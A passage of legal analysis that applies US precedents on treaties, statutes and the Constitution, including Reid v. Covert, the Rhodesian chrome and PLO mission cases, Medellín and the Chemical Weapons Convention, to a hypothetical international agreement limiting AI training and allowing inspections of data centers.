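One argument was historical, and Brownell had made it too. The United States had made important treaties before it had a Constitution, including the 1783 peace with Britain. Those treaties could not have been made in pursuance of the Constitution, so the framers chose broader words to keep them in force. Another argument was that if a treaty could override a constitutional prohibition, the President and the Senate could in effect amend the Constitution without following Article V.

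The remaining argument is the one that people quote when they cite *Reid* on the power of Congress. It runs as follows:

1. Every act of Congress must comply with the Constitution.
2. An act of Congress has the same rank as a treaty, and a later act that is inconsistent with a treaty "renders the treaty null" to the extent of the conflict.
3. If treaties did not have to comply with the Constitution, a measure that was free of constitutional limits would give way to one that was subject to them. Black called this "completely anomalous".
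4. Treaties must therefore comply with the Constitution as well. So must executive agreements, which nobody could claim rank higher than treaties.

Without the second step, the government could have replied that treaties are a separate kind of law with their own test of validity, so limits on Congress don't establish limits on treaties. The last-in-time rule made that reply hard to defend because it puts treaties on the same level as statutes. Black could rely on precedent for the rule instead of arguing for it, and he quoted *Whitney v. Robertson* and cited the *Head Money Cases* and *Chae Chan Ping* in a footnote.

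The decision in *Reid* did not depend on whether the statute or the agreement came later, because the two did not conflict. The military code applied "subject to" any treaty or agreement, and the agreements with Britain and Japan allowed the same trials as the code. The word "null" is also too strong if it suggests that the treaty ceases to exist, since in the cases Black cited, the statute displaced the treaty only as domestic law.

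Black's argument from rank is persuasive but not conclusive. A constitution could let treaties restrict rights and also let the legislature cancel those treaties. This would be odd, as Black said, but not contradictory. His arguments from history and from Article V are stronger because they explain why the American Constitution does not work that way.

Only four justices signed this reasoning. Frankfurter and Harlan treated the cases as being about Congress's power to regulate the armed forces, and the dissent in *Reid v. Covert* said the cases did not concern the relationship between treaties and the Constitution. The lack of a majority matters less because the principle was not new. As Brownell had reminded the senators, the Court said in *The Cherokee Tobacco* that a treaty "cannot change the Constitution", in the same opinion that allowed Congress to override a treaty.

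### What the Constitution would require of an AI agreement

An AI agreement would therefore face a constitutional limit that does not depend on what a later Congress does. A provision that violates the Bill of Rights is invalid in American courts from the start, even if every senator consented to it and Congress passed a statute to implement it.

If an agreement let international inspectors enter American data centers to check what companies were training, a company could challenge an inspection as an unreasonable search under the Fourth Amendment, just as it could challenge one authorized by an ordinary federal statute. A licensing system for large training runs would have to give applicants due process, and if the government took a company's property, it would owe compensation under the Fifth Amendment. A ban on publishing research or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI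 system, would raise First Amendment questions. It is unsettled how far that amendment protects model weights.

Companies in the United States would be in a simpler position than Covert and Smith, who first had to show that the Constitution protected them abroad. These guarantees restrict how the government may carry out inspections and licensing but do not rule out either, and a court may require only a warrant or a fair hearing. Supporters of an agreement could still use *Missouri v. Holland* to argue that a valid treaty helps justify a federal law on a subject said to belong to the states, but a treaty could not justify a search that the Fourth Amendment forbids.

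A ruling of this kind could put the United States in breach even though Congress had done nothing. The Constitution is internal law, so if a court blocked an inspection the United States had promised, the other parties could still demand it. The Vienna Convention's narrow exception, for rules about who may conclude treaties, would probably not help, because the dispute would be about what a treaty may contain.

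*Reid* itself could have caused such a problem. The United States had promised Britain that American military courts would be able to punish crimes by soldiers' families, but the Court decided that those courts could not try family members for capital crimes in peacetime. By then, however, a newer NATO agreement gave the host country the first right to try family members for acts that were crimes under both countries' laws. Negotiators can avoid the problem by writing the treaty to allow for constitutional procedures, as the chemical weapons treaty does for inspections of private firms.

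Black wrote that the country can amend the Constitution if a commitment cannot be made to fit it. He added that the states had taken less than two years on average to ratify each of the 22 amendments adopted by then. His average excludes failed proposals, including Bricker's.

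## Rhodesian chrome and the PLO mission: when a court finds an override and when it does not

The last-in-time rule matters only when a statute and a treaty conflict, so a court first has to decide whether they do. Two federal courts reached opposite conclusions about statutes that appeared to conflict with US obligations to the United Nations. In 1972 an appeals court in Washington held that Congress had overridden a UN embargo to let in chrome from Rhodesia. In 1988 a trial judge in New York held that Congress had not overridden the agreement protecting missions to the UN when it banned offices of the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO). Both statutes applied "notwithstanding" other provisions of law, and neither mentioned a treaty.

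### Chrome from Rhodesia

Southern Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, was a British colony whose white minority government declared independence in 1965 rather than accept majority rule. In December 1966 the UN Security Council ordered member states to impose a trade embargo on it (Resolution 232), and the United States voted in favor. The Council widened the embargo in May 1968 (Resolution 253). The UN Charter, a treaty, requires members to carry out such decisions. The US President made violating the embargo a crime.

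Rhodesia was an important source of chromite, the ore that supplies chromium for stainless steel. In 1970, while the United States was observing the embargo, it got 60% of its metallurgical chromite from the Soviet Union. Senator Harry Byrd Jr. of Virginia and his supporters argued that the embargo made the country dependent on its main rival for a strategic material. President Nixon signed their amendment on 17 November 1971 as part of a military procurement law. The amendment did not name Rhodesia, but it stopped the President from banning imports of a strategic material from a non-Communist country as long as the same material could legally be imported from Communist countries.

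American companies imported $13.3 million of Rhodesian chrome, nickel and asbestos in 1972, according to WordDisk's *Byrd Amendment (1971)*. By 1976 Rhodesia supplied an estimated 17% of US chrome imports.

Charles Diggs, a congressman from Michigan, and other opponents of the Rhodesian government sued to stop the trade. The plaintiffs included Rhodesians who could not go home, members of Congress whom Rhodesia had refused to admit, and a church group whose missionaries it had deported. In the D.C. Circuit's *Diggs v. Shultz* (1972), Judge Carl McGowan accepted that they could sue, because the UN intended the embargo to change the government that had harmed them, and the imports weakened the embargo.

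The plaintiffs still lost. They conceded that Congress could override a treaty but argued that the President could obey both the Byrd Amendment and the UN, either by banning Soviet chrome as well or by taking chrome off the list of strategic materials. McGowan thought neither was a real choice. Banning Soviet chrome meant giving up the main supplier, which was a serious step in foreign policy, and taking chrome off the list made sense only if the country no longer needed it for defense. He also thought a court should not force either decision on the President. He wrote that the amendment was meant to take the United States out of the boycott "in blatant disregard of our treaty undertakings", and that every member of Congress who voted on it knew this.

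Diggs and the others also argued that the UN Charter was stronger than an ordinary treaty, so Congress could disregard a Security Council decision only by leaving the UN. McGowan found no evidence that the United States had joined on those terms. On his reasoning, if an AI agreement let an international body make binding decisions, Congress could override one of them in American law while the United States remained a party to the agreement.

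McGowan concluded that "Congress can denounce treaties if it sees fit to do so". The word "denounce" is misleading, because in international law a country denounces a treaty by giving formal notice that it is leaving, and the United States had given none. In February 1972 the Security Council had reaffirmed the embargo and declared that any national legislation allowing imports of Rhodesian chrome would be "contrary to the obligations of States". The United States was therefore openly breaking an embargo that still bound it.

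The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, which left the matter to Congress. On 25 September 1975 the House took up a bill to end the exception for Rhodesian chrome. In the Congressional Record's *Rhodesian Chrome* (1975), one opponent of the bill complains of "hypocrisy" and recommends a pamphlet by American steel producers. The House voted the bill down. That November, President Ford's staff looked into reviving the issue and switching some votes, according to a White House memorandum in Connor (1975), *Rhodesian Chrome*. Congress did not give the President back the power to keep Rhodesian chrome out until March 1977, at President Carter's request. By then the United States had been in breach for about five years, which had somewhat harmed its relations with black African countries.

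### If Congress thought an AI limit helped China

Supporters of the Byrd Amendment could talk about Soviet chrome instead of defending white rule in Rhodesia. Members of Congress who disliked an international limit on AI development could likewise say that it held American companies back while Chinese ones caught up. They could also copy the amendment's form by barring the President from enforcing the limit on American companies as long as China allowed its own companies to exceed it.

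The parallel is close if China stays out of the agreement and much weaker if China joins. The embargo stopped Rhodesian exports without restricting Soviet mines, so the Soviet Union gained a customer whenever another country complied. If China joined, the agreement would restrict Chinese developers too, and members of Congress seeking an override would have to argue that China was cheating or that nobody could tell whether it was.

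A breach would also have different consequences. The UN kept its embargo in place for years after the United States broke it. A limit on AI would probably depend on the few countries with most of the computing power, and if the United States ignored it, China would have little reason to comply. Under the Vienna Convention, a sufficiently serious breach can entitle other parties to suspend a treaty. A statute passed out of fear of Chinese AI could therefore free China from the limit. That ought to make Congress more cautious than it was in 1971, when the likely result was diplomatic embarrassment.

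### The PLO's office in New York

The 1947 Headquarters Agreement sets out the United States' obligations as host of the UN. Both houses of Congress approved it by joint resolution, which makes it a congressional-executive agreement, though the judge in the PLO case called it a treaty because the same rules applied. The agreement forbids federal, state and local authorities to "impose any impediments" to travel to the headquarters by people the UN has invited on official business. In 1974 the UN invited the PLO to take part as an observer, and the PLO opened a mission in New York.

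In October 1986 members of Congress asked the State Department to close the PLO's offices in the United States. When that failed, they proposed legislation. Senator Charles Grassley of Iowa added what became the Anti-Terrorism Act of 1987 to a State Department funding bill on the Senate floor, without committee hearings. The Act made it illegal to maintain a PLO office in the United States "notwithstanding any provision of law to the contrary". Before the final votes, the State Department warned Congress that the bill arguably conflicted with the Headquarters Agreement but would prevail over it domestically because it was the later law.

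The government then had to enforce an act that its diplomats had opposed. On 11 March 1988 the Attorney General told the PLO that its mission would be illegal from 21 March. On 21 March the government sued to close it.

The UN wanted arbitration instead. Under the Headquarters Agreement, disputes that the two sides cannot settle go to a tribunal of three arbitrators, but the United States refused to take part. On 2 March the General Assembly had asked the International Court of Justice whether the United States had to arbitrate. On 26 April the court advised that it did, but left the arbitrators to decide whether closing the mission would break the agreement.

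Judge Edmund Palmieri ruled on the government's lawsuit on 29 June. His opinion, printed in full in the United Nations' *Report of the Committee on Relations with the Host Country* (1988), gave the World Court's advice little effect. He thought that only the President could decide whether to arbitrate with the UN, and that American courts had to interpret an American statute for themselves.

Palmieri nevertheless reached a result that suited the UN. He found that the Headquarters Agreement protected the mission, because the PLO's representatives could hardly do their work at the UN without an office and because the United States had accepted observer missions for forty years. He then looked for a clear sign that Congress had meant to override the agreement and found none.

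The Act mentioned neither the mission nor the agreement. Its "notwithstanding" clause covered other provisions of law but did not mention treaties. Another section of the same legislation did, referring to "United States law (including any treaty)". Supporters had denied any conflict, and Grassley told the Senate that the United States had "no international legal obligation" that would prevent it from closing the mission. Senator Claiborne Pell, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee and voted for the bill, suggested just before it passed that the agreement might prevail over it, and nobody replied. Palmieri therefore read the Act as banning the PLO's other offices and activities in the United States, but not the mission.

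The government had sixty days to appeal and decided not to. The mission stayed open, and the United States kept its promise.

The ruling is hard to reconcile with part of the record. When members of both houses met to agree on a final bill, the House's negotiators voted 11 to 8 against exempting the mission, and several supporters had said openly that the bill would close it. But they thought the United States was free to close it, so none of them announced an intention to break an agreement. Palmieri required Congress to intend the breach itself, which is a much higher standard than intending the act that causes it.

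### The presumption against a breach

Palmieri relied on a rule of interpretation that goes back to a naval capture in 1800. That April, the schooner *Jane* sailed from Baltimore under American ownership, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *The Charming Betsy* (1804). Jared Shattuck, a merchant on the Danish island of St. Thomas who had sworn allegiance to Denmark, bought her, renamed her the *Charming Betsy* and sent her to the French island of Guadeloupe. A French privateer captured her on the way, and then an American warship took her from the French.

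Congress had banned trade with French territory during an undeclared naval war, and the American captain treated the voyage as a violation. If the ban covered Shattuck, the United States would be punishing a Danish subject for trade that international law allowed him. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the ban did not cover him and that the capture was illegal. It said judges should never read a statute "to violate the law of nations" if another reading is possible.

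Lawyers call this principle the Charming Betsy canon. Courts first applied it to customary international law and later to treaties as well. In *Chew Heong v. United States* (1884), the Supreme Court refused to read a law requiring return certificates as barring a Chinese laborer who had left the country before the certificates existed. Justice Stephen Field objected that the majority had practically rewritten the law to save the treaty. Congress amended the law four years later, and Field wrote the opinion upholding the change when Chae Chan Ping challenged it.

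The U.S. Supreme Court stated the principle more strongly in *Cook v. United States* (1933), a case about smuggling during Prohibition. In 1922 Congress had authorized the Coast Guard to board ships within twelve miles of the coast. Britain protested when the United States seized British ships carrying liquor outside U.S. territorial waters, which extended three miles from shore. A 1924 treaty settled the dispute by letting the Coast Guard search suspected British ships only within one hour's sailing distance of the coast. In 1930 Congress re-enacted the 1922 provision word for word in a new tariff act.

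That November the Coast Guard boarded the *Mazel Tov*, a British ship carrying undeclared liquor, 11½ miles off Massachusetts. The ship was inside the statute's twelve-mile limit but, because its top speed was ten miles an hour, outside the treaty's. The government argued that the 1930 act, as the later law, had restored the statute's limit. Justice Louis Brandeis answered that a later statute does not displace a treaty unless Congress has "clearly expressed" that purpose. The committee reports and debates on the 1930 act had not mentioned the treaty, and officials had followed the treaty's limit both before and after the act passed. The Court threw out the case against the ship and its cargo.

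McGowan knew this line of cases too, since Diggs's lawyers had relied on it. The wording of the statutes does not explain why he and Palmieri reached different results, because the Byrd Amendment applied "notwithstanding any other provision of law", almost the same phrase that Palmieri found too vague.

But nobody who voted on the Byrd Amendment doubted that it would break the embargo, whereas supporters of the Anti-Terrorism Act insisted that it violated no US commitment. The Anti-Terrorism Act could also close the PLO's other offices without touching the mission, but the point of the Byrd Amendment was to reopen trade with Rhodesia. Judge Palmieri could protect the agreement by refusing the government's request to close an office. To protect the embargo, Judge McGowan would have had to tell the President to ban Soviet chrome or revise the list of strategic materials.

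### Must Congress intend to override?

Palmieri quoted the 1988 edition of the American Law Institute's *Restatement*, an influential summary of American foreign relations law. Under that edition, a statute displaces an earlier treaty provision only if courts cannot fairly reconcile the two and Congress's purpose to supersede the treaty is clear. Under section 309 of the current edition, the *Restatement (Fourth)* of 2018, courts still try to reconcile the texts and apply the last-in-time rule, but the section leaves open whether Congress must also show that it intended to override the treaty.

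If Congress can override a treaty without intending to, the Charming Betsy canon only helps judges choose between possible readings of a statute. When a later statute has only one possible reading and it contradicts the treaty, the statute prevails, even if nobody in Congress had heard of the treaty. If intent is necessary, courts keep applying the treaty until Congress shows that it knew about the conflict and chose to override the treaty. *Cook* supports requiring intent, but in *Breard v. Greene* (1998) the Supreme Court suggested that a statute could displace a consular treaty that it never mentioned.

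Congress can make its intent to override a treaty clear in a few words. In 1988 it provided that certain tax changes "shall apply notwithstanding any treaty obligation of the United States" then in effect. If the stricter view is correct, an AI treaty would be well protected against a hurried rider or an unforeseen conflict with a general law on computing or trade, but not against a Congress willing to vote openly for a breach. Some members might be unwilling to do that. Congress could have passed a clearer law after Palmieri's ruling, as it had after *Chew Heong*, but it never did.

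The canon may now carry more weight when a federal agency has interpreted the statute. Until 2024, courts generally deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law, and *The Charming Betsy Canon* (2025) explains that this deference could conflict with the presumption in favor of international law. The Supreme Court ended that deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* and told judges to find the best reading themselves, using every relevant tool of interpretation. If an agency read an ambiguous AI statute as permission to ignore a treaty, a court would therefore be freer to reject that reading.

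### Which date counts

The last-in-time rule is simple to apply to one treaty and one statute. It is harder to apply when either is later repeated or amended. In *Cook*, Congress reenacted an old statute after a treaty was made, and the Court did not treat the repeated text as a new decision to displace the treaty. In tax cases, the United States and another country have amended a treaty after Congress overrode part of it, and courts have had to decide whether the amendment restores that part.

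The United States taxes its citizens wherever they live. In its tax treaty with Canada, in force since 1984, it promised Americans credit for income tax they paid there. In 1986 Congress limited foreign tax credits so that they could cancel only 90% of the alternative minimum tax, which is designed to make people with substantial incomes pay something even if they have many deductions and credits. The 1988 "notwithstanding" clause made clear that this limit applied despite existing treaties.

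Tom and Louise Kappus, Americans living in Canada, claimed full credit on their 1997 return, and the tax authorities charged them $6,152. The two countries had amended the treaty in 1995 and 1997. The couple argued that each amendment reaffirmed the whole treaty and so made it later than the 1986 limit.

Judge Merrick Garland rejected that argument in the D.C. Circuit's *Kappus v. Commissioner* (2003). The amendments had not changed the paragraphs on the credit the couple claimed. Courts are reluctant to find that a new law has repealed an old one by implication, and the Supreme Court had said in 1907 that the same reluctance applies to treaties. A later treaty displaces an earlier statute by implication only if the two are "absolutely incompatible". Garland accepted that an amendment could revive an overridden provision if the amendment's text or drafting history showed that the parties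 meant to recommit themselves to that provision, but he saw no such evidence. He did not decide whether the statute had conflicted with the treaty, which he called an "extremely close" question.

The Tax Court followed *Kappus* in 2008 in a case brought by another couple in Canada, William and Judith Jamieson. The countries had amended other parts of the same treaty article after the statute but left the disputed paragraph as it was. *How Do You Interpret the Last-in-Time Rule?* (2008), a post on the law blog Opinio Juris, found it "more than a little curious" that a statute could defeat a treaty provision amended after it, which would be odd but is not quite what happened. The D.C. Circuit upheld the ruling in *Jamieson v. Commissioner* (2009).

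*Cook* and *Kappus* are consistent because, in both, the date that counts is when Congress or the treaty partners last made a decision about the point in dispute. There is no override when Congress only repeats old wording or when the treaty partners only amend other provisions. Congress repealed the 90% limit in 2004, which gave taxpayers the full credit back without any change to the treaty.

In May 2025 the House passed a tax bill containing a much broader treaty override. Its proposed section 899 would have raised taxes on investors and companies from countries whose own taxes the United States considered unfair, even where a treaty set a lower rate. Congress dropped the section before the bill became law that July, after the Treasury reached an understanding with other leading economies about sparing American companies from parts of a global minimum tax. The threat of breaking treaties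 may have helped win that concession.

### Treaties that make room for later law

A treaty can also leave Congress free to change its effect, in which case there is nothing to override. The US tax treaty with Canada promises a credit for Canadian tax "subject to the limitations of the law of the United States", which Congress may amend without changing the general principle. Paul Bruyea, an American in British Columbia, sold property there in 2015 and paid Canadian tax on the gain. He also owed $263,523 under a 3.8% US tax on investment income, which Congress had created in 2010, and he claimed a credit against it for the Canadian tax.

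A trial court agreed with Bruyea, but a federal appeals court reversed on 31 August 2026 in *Estate of Paul Bruyea v. United States* (LAW.co, 2026). The American tax code allows foreign tax credits only against the taxes in one of its chapters, and Congress had put the 2010 tax in another. The judges read the treaty's reference to US law as including that restriction. Because they saw no conflict between the treaty and the statute, the presumption against a breach could not help Bruyea, and they did not need the last-in-time rule.

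Canada's tax agency seems to have taken Bruyea's side in a 2023 letter, so a treaty partner may think the United States has broken its promise even when an American court disagrees. The ruling also matters well beyond Canada. PwC's *Federal Circuit narrows treaty-based FTC relief* (2026) notes that the same court decided a case about the French treaty the same way on the same day, and many other American tax treaties contain similar wording. Negotiators of an AI agreement should be wary of such wording, because if a limit on training were "subject to national law", Congress might be able to weaken it without breaking the treaty.

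### When a tribunal rules after the statute

Some treaties let an international tribunal settle disputes about what they mean. Emily Bremer argues in *The Dynamic Last-in-Time Rule* (2012) that this should affect which law counts as the later one. If Congress overrides part of such a treaty but still lets the President take disputes to the tribunal, she would treat the President's choice to do so as the country's most recent decision. American courts could then follow the tribunal's ruling instead of the statute.

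Bremer's main example is the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations, under which the police must tell arrested foreigners that they can have their consulate informed. The United States ratified it in 1969, along with a protocol that sent disputes to the World Court. In 1996 Congress limited federal courts' power to reopen state convictions. Mexico sued in the World Court in 2003 over Mexicans on death row, and in 2004 the court ruled that the United States had to reconsider their convictions. On the usual view, a judge compares only the 1969 ratification with the 1996 statute, and the later statute prevails. Bremer would have the judge also consider the 2003 case and the 2004 ruling. The Supreme Court has leaned toward the usual view but had not settled the question when she wrote.

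Her proposal is less radical than it looks, because Congress could still override the tribunal's ruling with another statute, and courts could still refuse to apply a provision that was not self-executing. But the consular case is a poor example of a President making a new decision for the country. Mexico started the case, and the United States had agreed in 1969 to accept the World Court's jurisdiction over such disputes. The President could hardly have refused to take part without breaking another promise. Her argument would be stronger for a treaty that let the President choose whether to go to a tribunal in each dispute.

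### An AI limit that changes over time

AI agreements are likely to run into this problem because their technical limits will need frequent revision. Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing power, so a limit on the computing power used for training becomes less strict over time unless somebody lowers it.

Suppose the United States joins a treaty with such a limit in 2028. The limit is self-executing, but in 2030 Congress expressly allows American companies to exceed it. In 2032 the parties lower the limit. Whether American courts would enforce the new limit depends on how the parties made the change.

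If they adopted it as a formal amendment and the Senate consented, the amendment would be a later treaty provision on the exact point the statute covers. The case would resemble the first step in *Cook*, where the 1924 treaty narrowed what the 1922 act had allowed. The new limit should prevail, at least if it too is self-executing. But if the amendment changed only the inspection rules, *Kappus* suggests that the 2030 statute would still control how much computing power companies could use, unless the parties had made clear that they were also recommitting to the limit.

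Waiting for every country to ratify each change could take years, so the parties might instead let a technical committee revise the limit. The new limit would be harder to enforce in American courts, because neither the Senate nor Congress would have approved it. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2006), the D.C. Circuit refused to treat countries' decisions under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty protecting the ozone layer, as law enforceable in American courts. A committee's new limit would probably face the same objection even if Congress had never passed the 2030 statute. Bremer's reasoning might support treating the committee's decision as a new date, but she wrote about tribunals that settle disputes, and no court has adopted her view even for those.

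## Consular rights and chemical weapons: treaties that depend on Congress to act

Congress has to pass a law to override a treaty, but it can defeat a commitment that needs an implementing statute by letting the bill die in committee. This happened after the World Court ruled in 2004 on the cases of 51 Mexicans on death row whom American police had not told about their consular rights. Congress did implement the Chemical Weapons Convention, which is the closest precedent for an AI agreement because it opens private companies to international inspection. But it took eighteen months and added exceptions that critics consider contrary to the treaty.

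### A Paraguayan on death row in Virginia

The Vienna Convention on Consular Relations requires police to tell arrested foreigners that they have the right to contact their consulate. Consular officials can then help them find a lawyer, explain an unfamiliar legal system or ask for leniency. Americans arrested abroad depend on the same rule.

When Virginia police arrested Angel Breard, a citizen of Paraguay, for murder and attempted rape, they did not tell him that he could contact his consulate, as the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations requires. Prosecutors offered to give up the death penalty if he pleaded guilty. He refused and, against his lawyers' advice, testified at his 1993 trial, where he confessed. The court sentenced him to death. He first raised the treaty in 1996, in federal court, and later argued that consular officials might have persuaded him to take the plea.

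Paraguay sued the United States in the World Court on 3 April 1998. Six days later, the World Court asked the United States to take "all measures at its disposal" to keep Breard alive until it decided the case. Virginia had scheduled his execution for 9 p.m. on 14 April, and the US Supreme Court ruled that day.

In *Breard v. Greene* (1998), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the treaty claim for two reasons. First, Breard had never raised it in the state courts, which normally forfeits a claim in federal court. The treaty did not change this, because it leaves procedure largely to local law. Second, under a 1996 statute, a prisoner who has not developed the facts of a claim in state court, including a claim under "treaties of the United States", generally cannot get a federal hearing on it. Citing *Reid v. Covert* and *Whitney v. Robertson*, the Court held that this statute, as the later law,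 limited what Breard could obtain under the 1969 treaty. Without a hearing, he could not show that a call to the consulate would have made a difference.

The Secretary of State had asked Virginia's governor to wait for the World Court. The governor declined, and Virginia executed Breard that night.

Scholars differ on how much the case settled. In *Supreme Law of the Land?*, Fox, Dubinsky and Roth list it among three major decisions that strengthened the limits on treaty claims. Bremer thinks the Court only suggested that the 1996 statute displaced the treaty. Her caution is reasonable, since the Court's first reason was enough to defeat Breard's claim and the justices wrote in a hurry. Justice John Paul Stevens dissented only because of that hurry. Five years later, in another consular case, *Torres v. Mullin, Warden*, he wrote that he should have objected to the ruling itself.

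After 1996, police still had to tell foreign detainees of their right to contact their consulate, but Congress had restricted the hearings in which prisoners could prove that a breach of this duty had harmed them. The same restriction applied to constitutional claims. An AI treaty could lose force in the same way, through a general law on court procedure written without AI in mind.

### The Avena judgment and the President's order

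Mexico brought a larger case, and in the *Avena* judgment of 31 March 2004 the World Court ordered "review and reconsideration" of 51 prisoners' convictions and sentences. The United States could choose how to do this, but it had to include prisoners who had raised the treaty too late under state law.

President George W. Bush decided to comply with the *Avena* judgment. On 28 February 2005 he issued a memorandum declaring that state courts would give effect to it. A week later his Secretary of State gave notice that the United States was leaving the optional protocol that let other countries take consular disputes to the World Court. Leaving prevented new cases under the protocol but did not cancel the duty to carry out *Avena*, as the government's own lawyers later said.

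José Medellín, one of the 51, had confessed to taking part in the 1993 rape and murder of two Houston teenagers. He asked the Texas courts to review his case, but Texas law restricts repeat petitions. The state's highest criminal court held that neither the World Court nor the President could set that law aside.

In March 2008, the U.S. Supreme Court agreed with Texas in *Medellin v. Texas*, by six votes to three, that state judges did not have to apply *Avena*. Nobody disputed that *Avena* bound the United States internationally.

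Under the UN Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with World Court decisions in cases to which it is a party. In *Medellín v. Texas*, Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for five justices, read this as a promise that governments would act later, much as John Marshall had read the Spanish land clause in *Foster v. Neilson*. If a country ignores a judgment, the Charter's remedy is a complaint to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto. Roberts inferred that the senators who accepted the Charter had expected to keep the option of not complying. He also pointed out that Medellín's lawyers had found no country whose courts treated World Court judgments as binding domestic law.

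That last argument is weaker than it looks, because in Britain and some other countries no treaty changes domestic law without an act of the legislature. Their practice is therefore poor evidence of what a treaty does under the American Supremacy Clause. The veto argument is stronger, because a government that can lawfully block enforcement of a ruling at the UN is unlikely to expect its own judges to enforce that ruling automatically.

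Bush's memorandum failed too. The government argued that the treaties had implicitly authorized the President to carry out the judgment. Roberts answered that the responsibility for turning a treaty of this kind into domestic law falls to Congress. He reasoned that when senators consent to a treaty on the understanding that it has no direct effect, they implicitly deny the President the power to give it that effect. A President may still comply by other lawful means, but cannot use the treaty to override state law.

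By the same reasoning, a President could not order an American company to stop training an AI system just because a treaty that is not self-executing forbids the training. The order would need another legal basis, such as an existing statute.

Lawyers still disagree about how broadly the decision applies. Some scholars think courts now presume that a treaty is not self-executing unless its text clearly shows otherwise. The Federal Judicial Center notes that others think the ruling applies only to its unusual facts, and that the current *Restatement* says it is hard to draw a clear test from the case.

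### The bills that never passed

Congress could have fixed the problem with a short statute. Representative Howard Berman of California introduced a bill on 14 July 2008 that would have let people sue over violations of their consular rights. It went to committee, and ProPublica's *Avena Case Implementation Act of 2008* (2008) lists no major action on it after that day.

Medellín asked for a delay so that Congress could consider the bill. The U.S. Supreme Court refused by five votes to four on 5 August, in a second *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), and Texas executed him the same day. The majority wrote that it was "up to Congress whether to implement" such a treaty, and that in four years Congress had only introduced a bill. Justice Stephen Breyer replied that until the March ruling, members of Congress could reasonably have thought no bill was necessary.

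The following January, in *Request for Interpretation of the Judgment of 31 March 2004* (2009), the International Court of Justice found unanimously that the execution had breached an order it had issued in July. It added that obstacles in domestic law "cannot relieve" the United States of its obligation, and that if one method of complying failed, the United States had to find another quickly. But it refused to hold that American courts must apply *Avena* directly, because the original judgment had never required that. Its ruling therefore did not contradict the Supreme Court's. The United States had an obligation to Mexico, but Congress had not given anyone in the United States the power to fulfill it.

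A second bill, which Senator Patrick Leahy of Vermont introduced in June 2011, had more support, with backing from the Obama administration. Humberto Leal, another of the 51, was due to be executed on 7 July, and the administration asked the U.S. Supreme Court to delay the execution until January so that Congress could consider the bill. The Court refused, again by five to four. The majority wrote, "Our task is to rule on what the law is ..." It added that Congress evidently did not consider the diplomatic consequences serious enough to pass a law.

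The Senate Judiciary Committee held its hearing on the bill twenty days after Leal's execution. *Statement of Under Secretary Patrick F. Kennedy* (Kennedy, 2011) contains the State Department's request for "swift enactment", partly to protect Americans arrested abroad. David Rivkin, a constitutional lawyer, praised the bill's aim but testified that he could not support it. LegiScan's *US SB1194* (2011) lists the hearing as the last action on the bill, which died in the Senate.

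American states had executed six of the 51 by December 2018, according to Mexico's draft resolution in the UN General Assembly, *Judgment of the International Court of Justice of 31 March 2004* (2018). The United Nations reported that the Assembly voted 69 to 4, with 66 abstentions, to call for immediate compliance, and that the United States voted against.

Mexico also overstated slightly when it wrote in its draft that none of the men had received the review they were owed. In 2004 an Oklahoma court ordered a hearing for Osbaldo Torres, one of the 51, and the governor commuted his death sentence the same day. Human Rights Watch's *US Respect World Court Order Halt Texas Executions* (2008) more carefully describes a failure in the "vast majority" of cases. Oklahoma chose to do what Texas refused to do, so willing state officials could still keep the promise in practice.

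Avoiding a vote is politically easier than overriding a treaty. Supporters of the Byrd Amendment had to win majorities in both houses to allow imports of Rhodesian chrome, while opponents of the consular bills only had to keep them from advancing. Courts also couldn't apply the presumption against a breach, because they use it to interpret statutes and there was no statute to interpret.

One remedy is for Congress to pass the necessary law before a dispute arises. Opinio Juris' *After Medellin* (2008) describes a proposal for a standing statute that would authorize the United States to comply with World Court decisions. Congress could similarly authorize an agency in advance to enforce revised technical limits under an AI agreement, though it could later withdraw that authority.

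### Foreign inspectors in American chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans making, keeping and using chemical weapons. Many of the ingredients also have ordinary uses; thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both ballpoint ink and mustard gas. Companies that handle large enough amounts of listed chemicals must therefore report to their governments. The governments pass the information to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which sends inspectors to check it. AI raises a similar problem, since a data center that can train an ordinary system may also be able to train a prohibited one, and private companies own most large data centers.

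The Senate consented to the Chemical Weapons Convention on 24 April 1997, by 74 votes to 26, after attaching 28 conditions. Senators voted down five others, including one that would have delayed ratification until Russia joined. One accepted condition required President Clinton to certify that no chemical sample taken in the United States would go to a foreign laboratory. Another required a search warrant whenever a site's owner refused an inspection. Clinton ratified the treaty the next day, and it took effect on 29 April.

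The first declarations were due thirty days later. The government reported on its military stockpile, but without an implementing statute it had no power to make private companies report. Congress attached the necessary provisions to a bill imposing sanctions over missile technology transfers to Iran, and Clinton vetoed the bill in June 1998 because of the sanctions. Congress passed the provisions that October as part of a large spending law.

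Even then the companies needed detailed rules. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (1999) were still a proposal in July 1999. American industry declarations reached The Hague in 2000, about three years late, and inspections of commercial plants began that spring. Other governments complained that their companies had been hosting inspectors while American companies had not.

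So the United States missed one of the first deadlines in a treaty it had pressed for, although Congress never voted to violate it. A similar delay would matter more under an AI agreement, because AI developers could train several generations of models in three years, while a chemical plant's work changes little from year to year.

### Warrants for inspections

The implementing statute is in the U.S. Code's title on foreign affairs, *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*. Officials must first ask a site's owner or manager for consent to inspect it, and that person may refuse "for any reason or no reason". The next step depends on the kind of inspection.

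For a routine inspection of a declared plant, the government must get an administrative warrant. A judge must issue it promptly if officials swear, among other things, that the treaty is in force for the United States, that the plant must report its activities, and that the inspectors chose the plant under the treaty's procedures. Officials do not need evidence that the company did anything wrong. For some lower-risk plants, the inspectors must choose at random, with the odds weighted by geography and by what they know about each site.

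In a challenge inspection, one country accuses another of cheating and asks for a search of a particular site, which may be undeclared. If the owner refuses, officials need a criminal search warrant, supported by probable cause to believe that someone has violated the statute. A foreign government's suspicion may not meet that standard. The treaty lets a country take account of its constitutional rules on searches, but the country must then make every reasonable effort to answer the accusation in another way.

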